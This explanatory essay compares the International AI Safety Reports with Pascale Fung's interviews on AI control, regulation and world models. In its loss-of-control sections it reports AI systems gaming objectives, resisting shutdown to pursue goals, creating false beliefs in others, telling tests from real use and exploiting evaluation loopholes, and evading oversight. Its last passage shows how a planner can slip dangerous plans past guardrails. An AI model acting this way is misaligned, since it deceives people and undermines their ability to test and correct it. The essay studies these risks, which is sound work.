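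The 2026 report covers fewer risks than the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. They argued that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower report would complement broader work such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They kept reliability and loss of control as the two kinds of malfunction.

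### Loss of control in the three editions

In the interim report, Bengio and his team called an AI system controllable if people could meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour. They judged the risk of losing control of 2024's AI systems to be negligible. Experts disagreed sharply about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The disagreement is hard to resolve because researchers have no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control is.

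The concern is mainly about AI agents. An AI system can "game" its objective by achieving it in a way its developers didn't want, and a more capable system can find more ways to do so. But some recent, more capable systems had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training and oversight. Bengio and his team therefore couldn't say whether control would get easier or harder.

Some mathematical models suggest that many idealised agents would resist interference. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, as does acquiring resources. But most of this research assumes that the agent has a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can strongly influence their systems' goals. Evidence from more realistic settings was weak in 2024. It included a few cases in which AI systems learned, without prompting, to create false beliefs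 in others because this helped them reach a goal.

People could also give up control voluntarily, by handing important decisions to AI under economic pressure or by relying on it too much. Permanently losing control of a system would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Bengio and his team point out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

The 2025 report reached the same conclusion about current systems and described a similar disagreement about future ones. It stated that for humans to lose control, a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control and must use them. It reported modest progress in these capabilities since the interim report, including in programming, using computers autonomously, gaining unauthorised access to other systems and finding ways to evade oversight.

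Bengio and colleagues still concluded in 2026, based on research published before December 2025, that current systems couldn't pose this risk. But by then agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models also distinguished tests from real use, and exploited loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it and differently after release, so passing the test is weaker evidence of safety.

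### Can people always keep control?

Fung discussed control in an interview for the Carnegie Council (2022), an ethics organisation, eight months before ChatGPT came out. She called the dangers of large language models real and urged her whole field to work on algorithms to control them. But she objected to stories in which machines decide to do harm. "In reality, in science, machines don't have agency," she told the interviewer, Anja Kaspersen. She compared the fear of AI to that of a person from the 16th century who sees cars and takes them for magical beings.

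Fung's argument depends on intention. Engineers can program a machine to respond with empathy, she said, but they can't give it compassion, because they don't know how to encode the intention behind it. The interim report's argument doesn't require intention in this sense. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, and an AI agent could obstruct its own shutdown for a similar reason. Even if Fung is right that machines have no agency, people could still lose control of them.

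Fung's views conflict more directly with the report's on switching systems off. When Kaspersen asked whether people could interrupt AI in a military system, Fung answered, "I think it is always possible," and added that it was "less of a technology issue and more of a governance issue". According to the interim report, if the risk of losing control turns out to be large, reducing it could require fundamental technical progress, perhaps after many years of preparation.

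Fung was speaking about the technology of 2022. One of her examples was a Chinese rule that requires internet companies to let users turn off recommendations. The interim report also found the systems of its time controllable, so her view conflicts with the report's only if her "always" includes much more capable agents.

A year later she sounded less confident. In *We need to talk about AI*, a World Economic Forum interview from May 2023, she compared large language models to "powerful wild beasts" that researchers still had to learn to tame. She didn't know whether making them beneficial would take a year or "another paradigm shift". When the host remarked that an AI hasn't signed a code of conduct, she replied, "They will not sign anything!" The transcript shows that she still thought engineers could build human values into the software.

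In June 2023 Fung told a conference in Tianjin, China, that having a human in the loop was not enough. Pomeroy and Torkington (2023), in *AMNC23*, quote her as saying that developers must also "fundamentally understand these models and align them with what humans want". This is close to the interim report, which describes methods for explaining a model's outputs as severely limited. According to a World Economic Forum transcript of the same session, she called it "a huge challenge" for engineers to work out alignment with human values, and added that ethicists don't necessarily understand the algorithms.

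### Release and regulation

In the May 2023 interview, Fung distinguished intended from unintended harm, which roughly matches the report's distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. Her examples of intended harm were misinformation, fake identities and online deception. For unintended harm, she described well-meaning people who build a health service on a chatbot without knowing that some of its answers are wrong. She worried that thousands of start-ups would make products that don't work as claimed, a problem the interim report covered a year later under product failures. Neither this interview nor the one from 2022 covers biological weapons, which have their own section in the 2026 report.

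Fung was encouraged by research but thought that companies were deploying systems too fast. She wanted developers to be confident that they could mitigate a system's harm before releasing it. The 2026 report suggests that this standard has become harder to meet, because it is now more difficult to test systems reliably before release. Fung didn't say how developers should measure their confidence or who should check it.

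The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it offers little to compare with Fung's views on regulation. In 2022 she favoured rules suited to each industry. In medicine, for example, new drugs need approval, and doctors won't accept many diagnostic algorithms that nobody can explain. She wanted AI products to come with warnings about their limits and potential harms, like the side effects listed with a medicine. She also thought users should be able to interrupt AI products.

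For weapons, Fung regarded the Geneva Conventions as a good model because they already govern new kinds of weapon. She thought technologists could then work out where a human must stay in control, though she acknowledged that "the whole story is not that simple". This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, since a hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same system. Rules about human control also work only if people have the technical means to enforce them, and whether they will have those means for future agents is disputed.

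Neither interview discusses open-weight models. The 2026 report says such models benefit research and business, especially where resources are scarce, but developers can't recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Meta's decision to release its Llama models is not evidence of Fung's own opinion.

The table compares Fung's views with the report's on some other issues, using the same interviews and the World Economic Forum's *Asia’s Generative AI Experts Call for Guardrails and Responsible Design* (2023), an account of the Tianjin session. All of Fung's statements in the table came before her advisory work.

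| Issue | The report | Fung | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A section in the interim report, dropped in 2026 | June 2023: models should be transparent so that researchers can moderate bias, and should learn from many languages | Agrees with the interim report |
| Jobs | 2026: no effect yet on overall employment, but weaker demand for some early-career workers | June 2023: machines may take over many skills, so schools should teach more humanities, arts and sciences | Different emphasis: she focuses on education |
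| Attachment to machines | 2026: a small share of users of AI companion apps show increased loneliness | March 2022: elderly people may become too attached to companion robots | Broad agreement |
| Inequality between countries | Interim report: a few Western countries and China dominate AI research | March 2022: unequal AI research could lead to more inequality in society | Agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No section in the interim or 2026 report | March 2022: the Geneva Conventions already apply | No direct comparison |

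### World models and AMI Labs

Since advising on the report, Fung has worked on AI that acts in the physical world. She was the first author of *Embodied AI Agents: Modeling the World*, a 2025 paper from Meta about virtual avatars, wearable devices and robots. Fung and her co-authors argue that such agents need a world model, a system that learns to predict how an environment changes. They also propose modelling the user's "mental world", including what the user intends. She is now a co-founder of AMI Labs, which builds world models. Another co-founder, Yann LeCun, is well known for his opinions on AI risk, but they are not evidence of hers.

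Fung described two kinds of agent in a talk on 7 July 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* gives an edited Chinese translation. One kind runs on smart glasses, sees and hears what the wearer does, remembers past events and offers help before the wearer asks. The other controls robots, drones or cars. The glasses could record bystanders, but privacy is one of the topics Bengio and colleagues dropped. The 2026 report does discuss early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and an assistant that coaches its wearer through everyday tasks might have that effect.

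According to AMI Labs, its models learn abstract representations of sensor data, ignore unpredictable details and predict the consequences of actions. An agent can then plan "subject to safety guardrails". In simplified form, such a system turns what its sensors detect into a representation s₀, then predicts the effect of each action in a possible plan:

ŝ₁ = P(s₀, a₁), ŝ₂ = P(ŝ₁, a₂), … , ŝₙ = P(ŝₙ₋₁, aₙ)

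P is the world model, each a is an action and each ŝ is a predicted state. The planner looks for the actions that bring ŝₙ closest to the goal, and rejects any plan in which a predicted state breaks a rule. For instance, a rule might require a robot arm to stay at least 30 cm from any person. An engineer can state that limit explicitly instead of hoping a language model has learned it from examples.

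AMI Labs presents its approach as suited to uses "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". In her ICML talk, Fung began her case by arguing that language models can't predict physical forces because they learn about the world second-hand, from text. She said a hallucination in text may be fairly harmless because the reader can deal with it afterwards, but a robot's hallucination can cause a collision. Bengio and colleagues also worry more about systems that act than about chatbots. But they describe layering several imperfect safeguards as a way to make AI systems more robust, whereas Fung wants a different kind of model.

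As evidence, she cited tests of physical understanding. On PhysBench, which has 10,000 questions about videos, images and text, people scored 95.9% and the best model that handles both images and language scored below 52%. On IntPhys 2, which tests intuitive physics, people were nearly perfect and generative models scored 55.6% at most. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) models, the type AMI favours, did better than the general-purpose models but worse than people.

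These results support her claim that language models understand physics poorly. They are weak evidence about safety, because neither test measures how often a robot hurts someone or breaks a rule. Another test in her talk included GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so some of the scores may understate what the leading models of 2026 can do. Fung also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

World models can hallucinate too. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) describe generative world models whose predicted videos look smooth but drift from what would really happen. They suggest this happens mostly in situations the training data cover poorly. JEPA models don't generate every pixel, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but they also learn from data and could go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, concludes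 that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is suitable for safety-critical use.

Guardrails would make an agent more controllable in the interim report's sense, because people could constrain what it does. But guardrails check predicted outcomes, and the search for a good plan can favor plans whose dangers the world model has missed. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans that would bring its arm too close to someone, and the world model wrongly predicts that 1% of them are safe, so ten dangerous plans pass the check. If reaching past the person is the quickest route to the goal, the planner may well choose one of those ten.
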